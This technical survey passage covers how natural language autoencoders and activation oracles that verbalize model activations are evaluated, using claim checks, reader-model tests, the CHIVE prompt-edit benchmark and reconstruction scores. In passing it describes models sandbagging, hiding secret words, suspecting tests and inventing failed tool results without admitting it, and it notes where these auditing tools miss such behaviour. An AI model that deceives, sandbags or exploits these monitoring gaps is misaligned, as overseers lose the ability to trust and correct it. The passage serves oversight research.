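AObench, from Bauer and colleagues, scores hallucination and specificity separately. For specificity, a judge decides whether the oracle's description of the model's reasoning is concrete, tied to the particular problem and possible to disprove. The hallucination score, where higher is better, averages four tests. The first checks whether the oracle has invented details, and the second whether it has mistaken the subject entirely, such as by describing a problem about ice cubes as one about hen houses. The third tests whether it notices missing information, and the fourth whether it can predict a number in a calculation. A vague answer can pass the test for invented details but not the prediction test, because the oracle has to name a number. Vagueness is therefore less effective at raising this average than it would be at raising the score on a plain claim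 check.

Bauer and colleagues suspected that the LatentQA training data encourages vague answers. Its questions are about details of a complicated prompt, and the activations may not contain the answers, so the oracle learns to guess or give general answers. They replaced this data with questions about what a model writes later in its reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the questions and tried to choose ones that could plausibly be answered from the activations but not from the preceding text.

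The new data made the oracle's answers more specific, but measured hallucination at first got worse. Bauer and colleagues explain that more specific claims give the judge more opportunities to find a mistake. Each later change to the training improved the hallucination score, which rose from 68.8 to 84.6 per cent. These changes included using activations from several layers and inserting them more strongly. Specificity rose from 0.076 in the original oracle to 0.205 in the final version, on a scale where chance scores zero. If Bauer and colleagues had measured only hallucination, they might have abandoned the new data after the first result, although it contributed more to the overall improvement than any other change.

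A verbalizer can raise its specificity score by inventing precise details. The score also depends on a judge, and Bauer and colleagues warn that judging vagueness reliably takes careful prompts and spot checks by hand.

### Rewarding accurate claims during training

Bazzani and Mossing used a claim check to train an NLA as well as to grade it. For each activation, the verbalizer writes eight explanations. Claude Opus 4.8 reads them along with the source text and four continuations that it can use to check predictions, and gives each explanation a score s from 1 to 9. The training then adds

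β(s − 5)/4, with β = 0.0213

to the usual reward for reconstruction. A score of 9 adds 0.0213, a score of 5 adds nothing, and a score of 1 subtracts 0.0213. These amounts are small but account for about half of the variation in the total reward.

A strict check against the source text alone would reject the early mention of "rabbit" in the couplet example. But if several sampled continuations end in "rabbit", the judge has evidence that the prediction was right.

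The rubric is designed to discourage vagueness. Specific, correct claims earn the most points, and statements true of almost any text earn almost none. Errors lower the score a lot, while claims about the model's inner state don't affect it. But the rubric also ranks a short, fully correct explanation above a detailed one with errors, which gives the verbalizer some incentive to omit doubtful claims.

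In earlier runs, Bazzani and Mossing penalized false claims throughout training. This reduced false claims but made the explanations vague and full of hedges. One source text announced a Korean language event with Cornell gift cards as a prize. The ordinary NLA's explanation placed the event at Loyola Chicago and attributed it to a UC Berkeley student group. The NLA trained with the penalty produced "Academic event or presentation announcement involving Korean language or cultural participation" and added that the setting was probably a university. For a text that listed the genres of a music collection, the ordinary NLA's explanation included a made-up blog in Washington DC, while the penalty-trained NLA's explanation described a "music listing involving release or artist context".

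In the Korean example, the vaguer explanation is arguably better. It keeps the language, the event and the university, and loses only wrong details. A reader would learn about as much from it and be less likely to be misled. But the verbalizer has not learned to identify Cornell, so the higher accuracy does not mean it extracts more from the activation. Bazzani and Mossing reached the same conclusion about these runs, so they shortened the supervision.

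In the final version, they trained three NLAs for 500 steps in the usual way, then added the judge's reward for only 50 more steps. Claim accuracy improved substantially, while Opus 4.8's vagueness rating rose only from 3.2 to 3.6. Most other test results did not change meaningfully, which also suggests the explanations had not lost much content.

The exception was the test with injected concepts, which the NLAs mentioned less often after the extra training. This may be because training with the judge taught them to stay close to the source text and its likely continuations, where injected concepts usually don't appear. If so, rewarding factual accuracy could also make an NLA less likely to report the hidden thoughts that an auditor most wants to see.

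### Claims about the model's thinking

A reader can use the source text to refute the claim that it mentions a king, but not the claim that the model suspects a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues state that their results on confabulation apply only to claims about the input text. The error rates above therefore don't directly measure how often an NLA is wrong about the model's thinking.

False claims that can be checked may still be a reason for caution about those that can't. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* quotes an earlier evaluation whose researchers put "low confidence" in the claims they could not verify if those they could verify were largely false. As *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* notes, Anthropic conceded when it announced NLAs that the same kind of problem might extend to claims about the model's reasoning, which are harder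 to verify. The way NLAs learn to write gives this concern some support. Claude Opus 4.5, which wrote the warm-start summaries for the Claude NLAs, could see the source text it was describing but could only guess what a language model would be "thinking about".

The error rate on checkable claims may not apply to claims about the model's thinking, though, because accuracy depends so much on the kind of claim. Claims about themes were right 40 percentage points more often than claims about details. "The model suspects a test" is more like a theme than an exact quotation, so it might be right more often than the average checkable claim. The error rate for themes would then be a better guide than the rate for all claims together.

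A claim that fails the check may still be the most interesting one in the explanation. Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian, and the explanation claimed that the user was a Russian speaker. Little in the prompt supports this, so a judge could reasonably count it as a confabulation. But the claim pointed to a real problem, which the researchers traced to faulty training data. Whether the claim counts as an error depends on whether the judge reads it as being about the user or about what the model had inferred.

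Supported claims have a similar limitation, since a claim can be true of the source text even if the model didn't use that information in its computation. Counting claims also misses anything the explanation leaves out. In one experiment in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, some multiple-choice prompts contained a hint, and rerunning the target model without the hint showed whether it had caused the answer. A simple classifier could detect from the activations whether it had, but the NLA explanations never mentioned the hint. An explanation that described the question correctly but left out the hint could have perfect claim accuracy.

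### Grading the four explanations

The source text for the four constructed explanations is a prompt in which a user demands the secret word. That word, "moon", does not appear in the prompt. (A) names the word, (B) describes it as Earth's natural satellite, (C) lists sun, star, moon, ship and snow as possible words, and (D) mentions only a word game with a hidden common noun. The table is based on the assumption that the judge accepts (D) as a reasonable reading of the prompt and treats each word in (C) as a separate claim.

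| Measure | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assertion risk, from the source text alone | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Claim accuracy, without uncheckable claims | no score | no score | no score | 100% |
| Claim accuracy, if the judge also knows the word | 100% | 100% | 20% | 100% |

A judge that sees only the source text rejects (A) and (B) or leaves them ungraded, because the prompt doesn't reveal the word. It passes (D), although (D) doesn't help the reader find the word. If the judge is given the word, (A) and (B) at best score the same as (D).

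A separate specificity score would penalize (D), but it would rate "The secret word is ship" as highly as (A). Only an explanation that scores well on both specificity and accuracy, from a judge that knows the secret word, is both definite and true.

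## Predicting text and behaviour from the explanation alone

Researchers can measure how much an explanation conveys, which a claim check doesn't do, by giving it to a reader model that cannot see the source text and asking a question with a known answer. The explanation gets credit if the reader does better with it than without it. Researchers call this property simulatability, because the reader has to simulate the text or the target model's behaviour. A vague explanation gets little credit because it doesn't help the reader choose between the possible answers. A false detail lowers the score only if it misleads the reader on the question asked.

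### Questions about the text

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used five evaluations to check whether NLA explanations become more informative during training. They chose cases where they could say in advance what an activation should contain. The evaluations include classifying a text, picking its true continuation and working out traits of a user, such as gender or occupation. In another, which Bazzani and Mossing describe, the target model reads about 30 multiple-choice questions, each with a black square next to one option. The square always marks the right answer or always marks a wrong one, and the explanation has to reveal which. Safety Sandbagging (sandbagging means underperforming on purpose) tests whether the explanation reveals if the model answered as it did out of ethical concern.

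Scores rose during training for all three Claude NLAs, but sometimes only slightly; on classification, the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 went from 83 to 86 per cent. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that the activation may not contain the needed information, that the evaluation may be noisy, or that the information may be hard to put into words. They also note that a language model with the full input would probably score high on all five evaluations. The scores can therefore show that one NLA is more informative than another, but not that an NLA reveals anything a reader couldn't get from the text.

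Lek and colleagues built similar tests for open models. Their reader, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, receives the explanation, a question and the possible answers, and chooses one. The classification test covers twelve tasks with 112 texts each. Some tasks concern meaning, such as topic or sentiment, and others grammar or whether a particular name occurs in the text. The continuation test uses 500 documents, and the reader chooses between ten candidates for the next 32 tokens. The behaviour test uses 248 real conversations with chatbots, and the reader chooses between answer, refusal and request for clarification.

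| Released NLA for | Classification (accuracy) | Continuation (accuracy) | Behaviour (macro-F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.4% | 98.0% | 82.7% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 84.7% | 96.6% | 83.4% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85.7% | 98.2% | 84.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7% | 99.0% | 65.1% |

Macro-F1 is the average of three F1 scores, one for each kind of response, so a reader can't score well by always predicting the most common kind. If the target model answered in 80 per cent of conversations, a reader that always predicted an answer would be right 80 per cent of the time but have a macro-F1 of only 30 per cent.

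The continuation scores are close to the maximum, probably because the topic and the last few words are often enough to rule out the wrong candidates. The NLA for Qwen2.5-7B scored 98 per cent on continuation despite its assertion risk of 93 per cent. The behaviour test may also allow a shortcut. Lek and colleagues take the activation at the first token of the target model's reply, so if the reply begins with "Sorry", the verbalizer may only have to convey that word.

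### Telling similar texts apart

An explanation that conveys only the topic can help with many of these questions. To test whether an explanation conveys more, Lek and colleagues compare it with a hard negative, the explanation of a very similar text with a different answer. In their example, one text says that Alice lent Bob a book, the other says that Bob lent Alice a book, and the question is who lent it. An explanation that mentions only the loan of a book fits both texts equally well.

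They formed 658 such pairs from the classification texts by matching texts with similar wording, then wrote one question for each pair that the two texts answer differently. The reader chooses between these two answers, and the researchers record the probability it gives to the correct one. They run each question with the answers in both orders, to cancel any preference for the first option. The measure is

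separation = log p(answer | matched) − log p(answer | hard negative)

where "matched" is the explanation of the right text. It is the sum of two parts:

gain = log p(answer | matched) − log p(answer | no explanation)

penalty = log p(answer | no explanation) − log p(answer | hard negative)

Suppose the reader gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9 with the matched explanation, 0.5 with no explanation and 0.3 with the hard negative. The gain is ln(0.9/0.5) = 0.59 nats, the penalty is ln(0.5/0.3) = 0.51 nats, and the separation is ln(0.9/0.3) = 1.10 nats. One nat is about 1.44 bits.

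A large penalty means that the hard negative describes its own text well, although it is easy to misread as harm done by a bad explanation. Both texts in a pair share the same question and the same two answers, so lowering the probability of one text's answer raises the probability of the other's by the same amount. In the example, the hard negative leads the reader to give a probability of 0.7 to the answer that is right for its own text.

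The penalty also grows much faster than the gain. If the reader gives the right answer a probability of 0.99 instead of 0.9 for both texts, the gain rises by 0.10 nats and the penalty by 2.30. With two possible answers, the gain cannot exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the penalty has no upper limit.

In the NLAs that Lek and colleagues trained, separation rose from 0.6–1.1 nats after the warm start to 1.2–2.4 nats within a few hundred updates. Most of the rise came from the penalty, which ended at 0.91–1.86 nats. The gain ended at 0.31–0.49 nats, or a typical probability of 0.7 to 0.8 for the correct answer. Some of the increase may reflect greater confidence on pairs that the reader already got right. The share of pairs answered correctly would show how much of it does.

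*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* uses a stricter test. A language model writes a short, true account of one aspect of a conversation, such as its topic or what the user asked for. It then changes one or two claims in the account to produce up to eight false versions, for instance by replacing "trademark" with "copyright". A judge uses the explanation to pick out the true account. The judge achieved only 12 per cent of the possible improvement over its floor with the explanations for Qwen2.5-7B, and about 25 per cent with those for Gemma-3-12B.

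An easier version replaces the rivals with true accounts of eight other conversations. In this version, the scoring methods gained 58 to 74 per cent for Qwen. The explanation is therefore usually enough to identify its conversation, but often not enough to tell whether the user asked about trademark or copyright. The paper predicted this because NLA training rewards an explanation for describing its own activation and does not require it to rule out a close alternative.

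Two other methods gave the judge only part of the possible improvement. On Gemma, the output of an activation oracle gave 19 per cent. The logit lens, which lists the words an activation would favour if it came from the last layer, gave at most 7 per cent. However, the oracle received only the general request "Describe this text", and a question about the conversation might have produced a more useful answer.

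The results of Lek and colleagues look better partly because their hard negatives are easier. Two texts with similar wording can still differ in many ways, any of which may help the reader tell them apart. When a rival account changes only one claim, the reader has to distinguish the two accounts by that claim alone.

### What the target model knows and why it answers

A person could check all of these facts by reading the text. Bazzani and Mossing looked for knowledge that Qwen3-8B has but can't or won't state when asked. They chose the age group of a blogger (901 posts), the period when an author wrote a book (996 excerpts from 1700 to 1920) and the native language of someone writing in English (849 essays). These attributes help a model predict the next word, but chat training probably doesn't teach it to talk about them. The researchers removed texts that stated or directly implied the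 answer.

The NLA explains activations from four to eight random positions in each text, and Claude Opus 4.8 judges which answers the explanations support. The judge can split credit between answers, so explanations that point equally to Japanese and Korean earn half a point if the writer is Japanese.

To check that the knowledge was latent, Bazzani and Mossing also used Qwen3-8B itself as the reader. It answered 32 wordings of each question, once from the text and once from the explanations, and was more accurate with the explanations for almost every wording. The reader was the same in both conditions, so the difference can't be due to a more knowledgeable reader. But the verbalizer's training might explain some of it. Its warm start used summaries by Claude Sonnet 4.6, which may have taught it to mention a text's period or its author's background. The reader also received eight samples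 for each position, so it could look for claims that recurred.

An auditor who has Opus 4.8 would gain less from the explanations, because Opus can recognize these attributes much better from the text itself.

Their hint-influence test concerns whether a hint caused an answer. Qwen3-8B reads 30 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark, with a black square next to each correct option, and then a final question where the square marks a wrong option. If Qwen chooses that option, it may have followed the square, or it might have chosen it anyway. The researchers therefore ask the final question five times with the square and five times without it. They count the hint as influential if Qwen picks the marked option with the square and the correct option without it, and as not influential if Qwen gives the same wrong answer either way. They drop questions where fewer than four of the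 five answers agree, which leaves 438 items of each type, matched on difficulty.

Opus 4.8 then reads an explanation of the activation at the last square and estimates the probability that the hint influenced Qwen. The score is the AUC of these estimates. Opus also sees 48 other explanations with their correct labels, so unlike an auditor with a single explanation, it can learn which phrases tend to accompany influence even if no explanation mentions influence explicitly.

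Judging whether a hint influenced Qwen's answer is harder than the question Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked about black squares, which was whether they mark the correct exam options. Anyone who knows the exam answers can check the squares from the text, but the text doesn't show what Qwen would have answered without a hint. Scores on hint influence rose only during the first 100 training steps. Changes to the NLA that improved most other scores, such as giving it activations from many layers, did not improve these.

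In Bazzani and Mossing's fabrication test, a tool fails and Qwen invents the result. They wrote 62 tasks, such as looking up an identifier or finding a citation, and kept those where Qwen reliably invents the missing value without admitting it. An explanation can reveal the invention with a phrase such as "mock license records". Results varied so much between NLAs with different random seeds that they don't use this test to compare designs. A reader of the transcript could probably also notice that Qwen never obtained the value, so success wouldn't show that the NLA was necessary.

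The transcript helps less in the three-guess version of taboo, which uses 20 taboo models with 100 prompts each. The secret word comes from the model's weights, and the activation is taken at the token that opens the model's reply, before the model has given a hint. If the secret were one of 1,000 equally likely nouns, three blind guesses would succeed only 0.3 per cent of the time.

### Predicting the effect of a changed prompt

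Auditors usually have the transcript and want to know why the model did something odd, so an explanation is useful to them only if it adds to what the transcript shows. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tests whether explanations do so using CHIVE, an automated pipeline that finds unexpected behaviour and investigates its causes by editing the prompt. The paper builds on a 2023 proposal that a good explanation should help an observer predict what a model would do on a different input.

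In one case, a user asked Gemma-3-27B to explain code with a function called randomNum(max, min). Gemma wrote that randomNum(10, 2) returns values from 2 to 9, although the true range is 2 to 11. It made this mistake in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigating agent renamed the parameters to "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in only 1 of 30, so the original names had apparently misled it.

For each target model, CHIVE starts from 4,714 prompts, mostly from a collection of real chatbot conversations, and samples 30 responses to each. Claude Opus 4.6 looks for unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30 per cent of the responses and writes a yes-or-no question that defines it. An Opus agent then runs about 10 to 15 experiments. In each, it edits the prompt and collects 30 new responses, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answers the yes-or-no question for every response. Finally, a judge rates how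 well the experiments support the agent's account of the cause, and CHIVE keeps investigations with an average rating of at least 8 out of 10.

Karvonen and colleagues take their reference answers only from the measured effects of the edits, because the agent's account may be partly wrong. Each test item states that a particular edit would change the rate of the behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. The statement counts as true if the edit changed the rate by 50 points or more, and false if by 15 points or less. They leave out edits with effects in between. This margin is useful because a rate near 50 per cent has a standard error of about 9 points with 30 responses. The false statements are plausible, since the agent thought those edits were worth trying.

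The researchers then removed statements with a vague cause, statements whose edits changed several things at once, and statements whose effects another agent could not reproduce. They also balanced the number of true and false statements. For Gemma-3-27B, these steps reduced the set from 4,433 statements to 1,294. Results on the full set led to the same conclusion.

A predictor model reads the transcript and one statement, then gives the probability that the statement is true. It does this either without tools or with up to five calls to one of three interpretability tools. An activation oracle answers questions about any passage, an NLA gives explanations for up to 32 tokens per call, and a sparse autoencoder breaks an activation down into labelled concepts. The predictor may not edit the prompt or the activations, because that would amount to running the experiment. The table gives the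 AUC for three predictors on the Gemma statements.

| Predictor sees | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.819 | 0.793 | 0.814 |
| Transcript and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.784 | 0.810 |
| Transcript and NLA | 0.812 | 0.654 | 0.808 |
| Transcript and sparse autoencoder | 0.809 | 0.746 | 0.812 |

No tool improved on the transcript alone, including when Qwen3-8B was the target model. Karvonen and colleagues varied the number of tool calls and tokens, which changed the AUC by between −0.012 and +0.004 relative to the transcript alone, with zero inside every 95 per cent interval. They also gave the predictor the NLA explanations for every token on short transcripts, and had Claude Fable 5 work overnight on better prompts and settings for each tool, but neither helped.

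The predictor did use what the tools returned. With the NLA, Opus changed its yes-or-no prediction on 16 per cent of the true statements and 10 per cent of the false ones. In more than 80 per cent of these changes, it switched to predicting that the edit would have no effect. As a result, its accuracy fell from 73 to 63 per cent on true statements and rose from 74 to 81 per cent on false ones.

An explanation can help or mislead the predictor. In one case, Gemma had misread the code "*&a5" as a trick to stop a compiler from optimizing. The predictor had to judge whether showing the code without its context would change the rate of some behaviour. The NLA explanations repeated the phrase about optimization at every token and never mentioned the context, which moved the predictor to the right answer. In another case, a user asked about goals on the streaming site Twitch, and Gemma filled in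 the name "xqc", which it had copied from a default setting elsewhere in the prompt. The NLA explanations described famous streamers, so the predictor wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference. Without the explanations, the predictor had noticed that the name occurred only in that setting.

The explanations usually mentioned both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never a connection between them. Opus found an explicit claim that one caused the other for only 3 of 479 true statements. Weaker clues appeared for 47 per cent of true statements and 30 per cent of false ones. On their own, these clues predicted the answer with an AUC of 0.60, but adding them to the transcript-only prediction raised its AUC by only 0.001, apparently because the predictor could already get the same clues from the transcript.

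This helps explain why verbalizers do well on taboo models and badly on CHIVE. An auditor of a taboo model can look for a concept that appears in the explanation but nowhere in the prompt. In CHIVE, the cause is normally in the prompt, along with many things that had no effect, so the explanation would have to identify which one mattered.

The negative result has limits. Nobody knows the best possible score, because some effects may be unpredictable without running the experiment. The test also covers only causes that a researcher can change by editing the prompt. A model's suspicion that it is being tested may be harder to remove cleanly, and auditors most want a verbalizer for causes of this kind. Karvonen and colleagues regard their result as negative evidence for those cases too. That seems fair, though the evidence is weaker there than for ordinary prompts.

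An investigation costs one or two dollars, so other researchers can produce such data in bulk. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) applied CHIVE to Qwen3.6-27B with 4,000 prompts and used about 5,000 of the resulting edits. It measured each rate from 10 responses instead of 30, which makes the individual labels noisier.

### What the reader contributes

A reader's score depends on its own knowledge as well as on the explanation. In CHIVE, Opus reached an AUC of 0.808 with the transcript and an NLA, and 0.814 without the NLA, so the NLA did not improve its score. The hard-negative test controls for prior knowledge by using questions that the reader cannot answer without an explanation. When the reader had no explanation, it was at chance on every pair.

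The reader's skill also matters, and can even reverse a result. Karvonen and colleagues trained target models to explain their own behaviour, then gave the explanations to reader models that judged statements about prompt edits. The explanations helped weak readers but misled strong ones, because they contained confident, specific predictions that were often wrong. These explanations did not describe activations, but the same could happen with a verbalizer. The NLA explanations for Gemma reduced Gemini's AUC by 0.14 and Opus's by less than 0.01. The two predictors chose their own tokens, so they did not read identical explanations, but Gemini may also have relied too heavily on the explanations it read.

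A capable reader can sometimes guess the cause of a behaviour without an explanation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend NLAs mainly for suggesting hypotheses that auditors can then check by other means. CHIVE doesn't test that use, so Karvonen and colleagues took four cases where an NLA had suggested a cause, described only the behaviour to Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5, and asked for five hypotheses. In each case, the models named the NLA's hypothesis among their first three guesses in at least 6 of 10 tries. They even guessed the faulty training data behind Claude's replies in Russian. But the descriptions were written by people who already knew the causes, which may have made guessing easier. An auditor would also still need to find out which of the three guesses was right.

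### Missing from the explanation or from the activation

When a reader can't predict the text or behaviour from an explanation, the explanation may be poor, or the activation may never have contained the answer. Researchers can check by training a probe, a simple classifier, on the activations themselves. If the probe succeeds where the reader failed, the activations contained useful information that was missing from the verbalizer's explanations.

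Sood used survey questions to compare a classifier trained on the words of the NLA explanations with a probe trained on the activations. The target model answered each question once normally and once after some influence, such as a claim that most people had chosen option C. Sood counted the influence as successful if the answer changed to the suggested option, and tested both the classifier and the probe on new questions.

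The explanations revealed the model's answer almost perfectly, with an AUC of at least 0.98. But when the influence was a claim about what most people chose, the Qwen model's explanations predicted whether that claim had changed the answer with an AUC of only 0.577. The model's answer alone gave 0.579, and the question text gave 0.614. A probe on a single dimension of the activation reached 0.765, and a probe on the whole activation reached 0.859.

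The gap was much smaller when the influence was a short biography with a stated preference. The explanations scored 0.601 and the full probe 0.683, while the one-dimensional probe was at chance. Sood also notes that the comparison favours the probe, which learns to answer exactly this question. The classifier for the explanations used the same labelled examples but counted only words and word pairs, so it could have missed causal claims that depend on sentence structure. Such claims seem rare, judging by the NLA explanations in CHIVE, so this probably accounts for little of the gap.

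*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* found a similar gap with hints in multiple-choice prompts. It also gives a theoretical limit on what an explanation can add. Let Y be a fact that the transcript settles, T the transcript, h the activation and Z the explanation. Then

I(Y; Z) ≤ I(Y; h) ≤ I(Y; T)

where I is the mutual information, or how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about the other. The activation depends on the fact only through the transcript, and the explanation depends on it only through the activation, so each step can lose information but not add any. An explanation can still be easier to use than the transcript, which may be why Qwen3-8B identified writers' native languages better from explanations than from their essays.

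The transcript doesn't limit what an explanation can reveal about the model's own processing, because activations also reflect the model's weights, which the transcript doesn't contain. An explanation could therefore give a reader information about a hidden word or a hint's effect that they couldn't get from the transcript.

Bazzani and Mossing diagnose failures by looking at how scores change during training. Scores on hint influence and blogger age stopped improving early, which could mean that the activations hold little more information about either property. Even Opus 4.8 is much worse at judging a blogger's age from the text than at judging a book's period. Scores on book period and mathematical reasoning rose, then fell while reconstruction kept improving, perhaps because the verbalizer dropped information that barely increased its reward. Scores on taboo kept rising for most of training,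 so more or better training might help.

Their explanation for hint influence is uncertain. They cite the CHIVE result as support, but CHIVE tested what verbalizers and sparse autoencoders could extract from the activations, not what the activations contained. Probes in the other two studies did find information about influence, though with different models and prompts. A probe on the same 876 activations would provide more direct evidence.

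If an activation lacks the answer, another layer or token position may contain it. Bazzani and Mossing's baseline NLA was trained on layer-24 activations, but it identified six secret words, including "moon", more reliably when given an activation from an earlier layer. Explanations of taboo models' activations mention the secret word far more often at the start of the reply than elsewhere, so averaging over more tokens lowers the score. In the fabrication test, averaging over more tokens helps until the window extends beyond the invented passage.

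### Grading the four explanations

A reader can grade the four constructed explanations by using each one to choose between "moon" and one other word. Explanation (A) names the moon, (B) describes it as Earth's natural satellite, (C) lists sun, star, moon, ship and snow, and (D) mentions only a word game with a hidden common noun. Suppose the reader gives a probability of 0.95 to the word an explanation favours, or 0.5 to each word if it favours neither. The hard negative for the separation comes from a taboo model that hides "ship", and each verbalizer describes that model in its usual style. We assume the verbalizer behind (C) writes the same list again.

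| Measure | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "moon" when the other word is "dance" | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Gain in nats | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0 |
| Probability of "moon" when the other word is "ship" | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Gain in nats | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0 | 0 |
| Separation in nats | 2.94 | 2.94 | 0 | 0 |

(A) and (B) get the same score, and (D) gets no credit for being true. The score for (C) depends entirely on which alternative is used, because its list rules out "dance" but not "ship".

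A question about behaviour could reverse the order. If the reader has to predict whether the target model will reveal its word, (D) suggests that it won't, since the game is to hide the word. (A) might lead the reader to expect the reply "moon", which the taboo model never gives when a user asks for the word directly.

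## Reconstructing the activation from the explanation

In a reconstruction test, a second model predicts the whole activation from the explanation, and the score depends on how close the prediction comes to the original. The test is therefore not limited to the questions a researcher thinks of asking, as a reader-model test is. It also needs no reference answer, labelled data or LLM judge, because the researcher always has the original activation. But the score only measures how similar the two vectors are, so an explanation full of false sentences can still score well.

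### From single neurons to whole activations

The method grew out of attempts to explain individual neurons. In 2023, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had a language model describe what activates each neuron in GPT-2, an early language model. A second model, the simulator, used the description to predict how strongly the neuron would activate on each token of a new text. The score was the correlation between the predicted and real values. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, point out that simulation takes a lot of compute and needs a fairly large model. Newer methods only require predicting whether a text contains any token that activates the neuron (detection) or whether one highlighted token does (fuzzing). Simulation also measures only correlation. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* notes that Bills and colleagues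 warned that a description can score well by capturing something that merely tends to accompany the real trigger.

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, use the same kind of score for models that they train to explain activations. Their target model is Llama-3.1-8B, and they mainly explain features, which are directions in its activation space that a sparse autoencoder has found. If a direction v responds to "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", a good explanation is "city names". The score of an explanation z is

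score(z) = average over texts of corr(⟨h_t, v⟩, â_t(z))

Here ⟨h_t, v⟩ measures how strongly the activation at token t points along v, and â_t(z) is the simulator's prediction for that token. In principle, the best training label for a direction is its highest-scoring explanation. For the features, the researchers took existing labels from Neuronpedia, a public database. They also had an LLM judge compare each new explanation with the existing label. Both scores are out of 100.

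| Source of the explanation | Judge | Simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Trained explainer (Llama-3.1-8B) | 76.2 | 45.1 |
| Label of the most similar training feature | 58.5 | 33.7 |
| SelfIE, best of five | 40.1 | 36.4 |
| Existing label | 100 | 43.3 |

The judge uses the existing label as the reference answer, so no explanation can score higher than the label. The simulator has no such limit, and under it the trained explainer scores slightly higher than the labels it was trained on. SelfIE also scores higher than the similar-feature baseline under the simulator, but 18 points lower under the judge. A description can differ from the label and still predict where the direction is active. But even the existing labels reach an average correlation of only 0.43, so a short phrase leaves most of the variation unpredicted.

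Li, Guo and colleagues also tried whole activations as v, so the explanation had to predict which other tokens have similar activations. The trained explainer scored 49.7 on this test. NLAs predict the vector itself, which is more direct.

### The fraction of variance explained

An NLA's reconstructor is a copy of the target model that stops at the layer the activation came from. It processes the explanation inside a fixed prompt, and a final linear step converts its vector at the last token into an estimate, ĥ. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train it to minimize the average squared distance from the real activation h, which they first scale to length 1:

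L = E ‖h − ĥ‖²

They report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − L / E ‖h − h̄‖²

E is the average over all activations in the test set, and h̄ is the average activation. Suppose the test set has only two activations, (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their average is (0.5, 0.5), and its squared distance from each is 0.5. If the reconstructor outputs (0.96, 0.28) for the first and (0.28, 0.96) for the second, the squared distance is 0.04² + 0.28² = 0.08 both times, and the FVE is 1 − 0.08/0.5 = 0.84. A reconstructor that ignored the explanations and always output the average would have an FVE of 0.

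The Claude NLAs have an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4 after the warm start and reach 0.6 to 0.8 by the end of training. FVE rises roughly with the logarithm of training steps, so each equal gain takes more steps than the last. For Gemma-3-27B, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues needed a day and a half on 16 H100s to raise FVE from 0.38 to 0.71.

FVE depends partly on how varied the test activations are, so an FVE of 0.7 does not mean that 70 per cent of the explanation is right. If the average squared distance of the activations in the example from their mean were only 0.1, the same error of 0.08 would give an FVE of 0.2. FVE also depends on which tokens are tested. *Some observations about NLA explanations* examined 40,000 explanations of Gemma 3 12B activations and found that activations on spaces and punctuation marks were hard to reconstruct, while those on whole words were easy. This is probably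 because a word such as "rhythmic" already suggests what the model is processing, while a space can occur almost anywhere. FVE figures are therefore comparable only for the same layer and the same test data.

FVE also weights each piece of information by how much it changes the activation, which may have little to do with how much an auditor cares about it. If a text's genre accounted for half of the variance and a hidden goal for 1 per cent, leaving the goal out of an explanation would lower FVE by only 0.01. *Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation* provides some evidence on this from an NLA for Qwen3.6-27B. It separates out the "J-space", a small part of the activation that Anthropic researchers had linked to what a model can put into words. The NLA reconstructed this part almost as well at the start of training as at the end, and about 95 per cent of the improvement came from the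 rest of the activation.

### Whether the reconstructor relies on true claims

If true claims help reconstruction more than false ones, deleting a true claim from an explanation should increase the reconstruction error more than deleting a false one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims one at a time and found this on average. Deleting a false claim related to the text also increased the error more than deleting an unrelated false one. But the results varied so much between texts that the change in error is a poor guide to whether a particular claim is true.

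Dingeto changes one claim at a time instead of deleting it, and calls the claim grounded if

r(z) − r(z with the claim changed) > τ

where r is a reconstruction score based on the angle between the vectors, with 0 for chance and 1 for a perfect match, and τ is a threshold. Explanations from the released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B had an average r of 0.84, but only 2.1 per cent of their 1,517 specific claims were grounded at a threshold of 0.05. Lowering the threshold to 0.02 raised the share to 4.2 per cent. Dingeto treats these figures as lower bounds, because a control test detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28 per cent of the time. If changing a claim has the same sensitivity, the true share at the 0.05 threshold would be about 7.5 per cent, which is still small. The score survived paraphrasing but collapsed when Dingeto masked the content words, so the general meaning of the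 explanation seems to carry most of it.

*Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation* appears to find the opposite. Its author rewrote 400 explanations in two ways and passed them to the same reconstructor. Replacing the names, numbers and quotations with others of the same type lowered FVE by 0.219, from about 0.41. Replacing the topics and styles while keeping the names lowered it by 0.072. In one explanation, changing "Bing Maps" to "Stripe Payment" and "Redmond, WA" to "Austin" lowered FVE by 0.89, while changing "technical geospatial context" to "financial accounting scenario" had almost no effect. Yet about 90 per cent of the specific claims had no support in the source text.

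The two results are compatible if false details are often close to the true ones. "Bing Maps" suggests software and maps even if the text is about another mapping service. In the explanation of the Jonn Hart sentence, the invented surnames "Gellell" and "Ellzell" closely resemble the real one, Grizzell. A reconstructor can use such clues, but loses them when someone replaces every name at once. Dingeto changed a single claim each time, so the rest of the explanation could still supply the same information. The replaced quotations may also have included the last words of the source text, which matter greatly for reconstruction.

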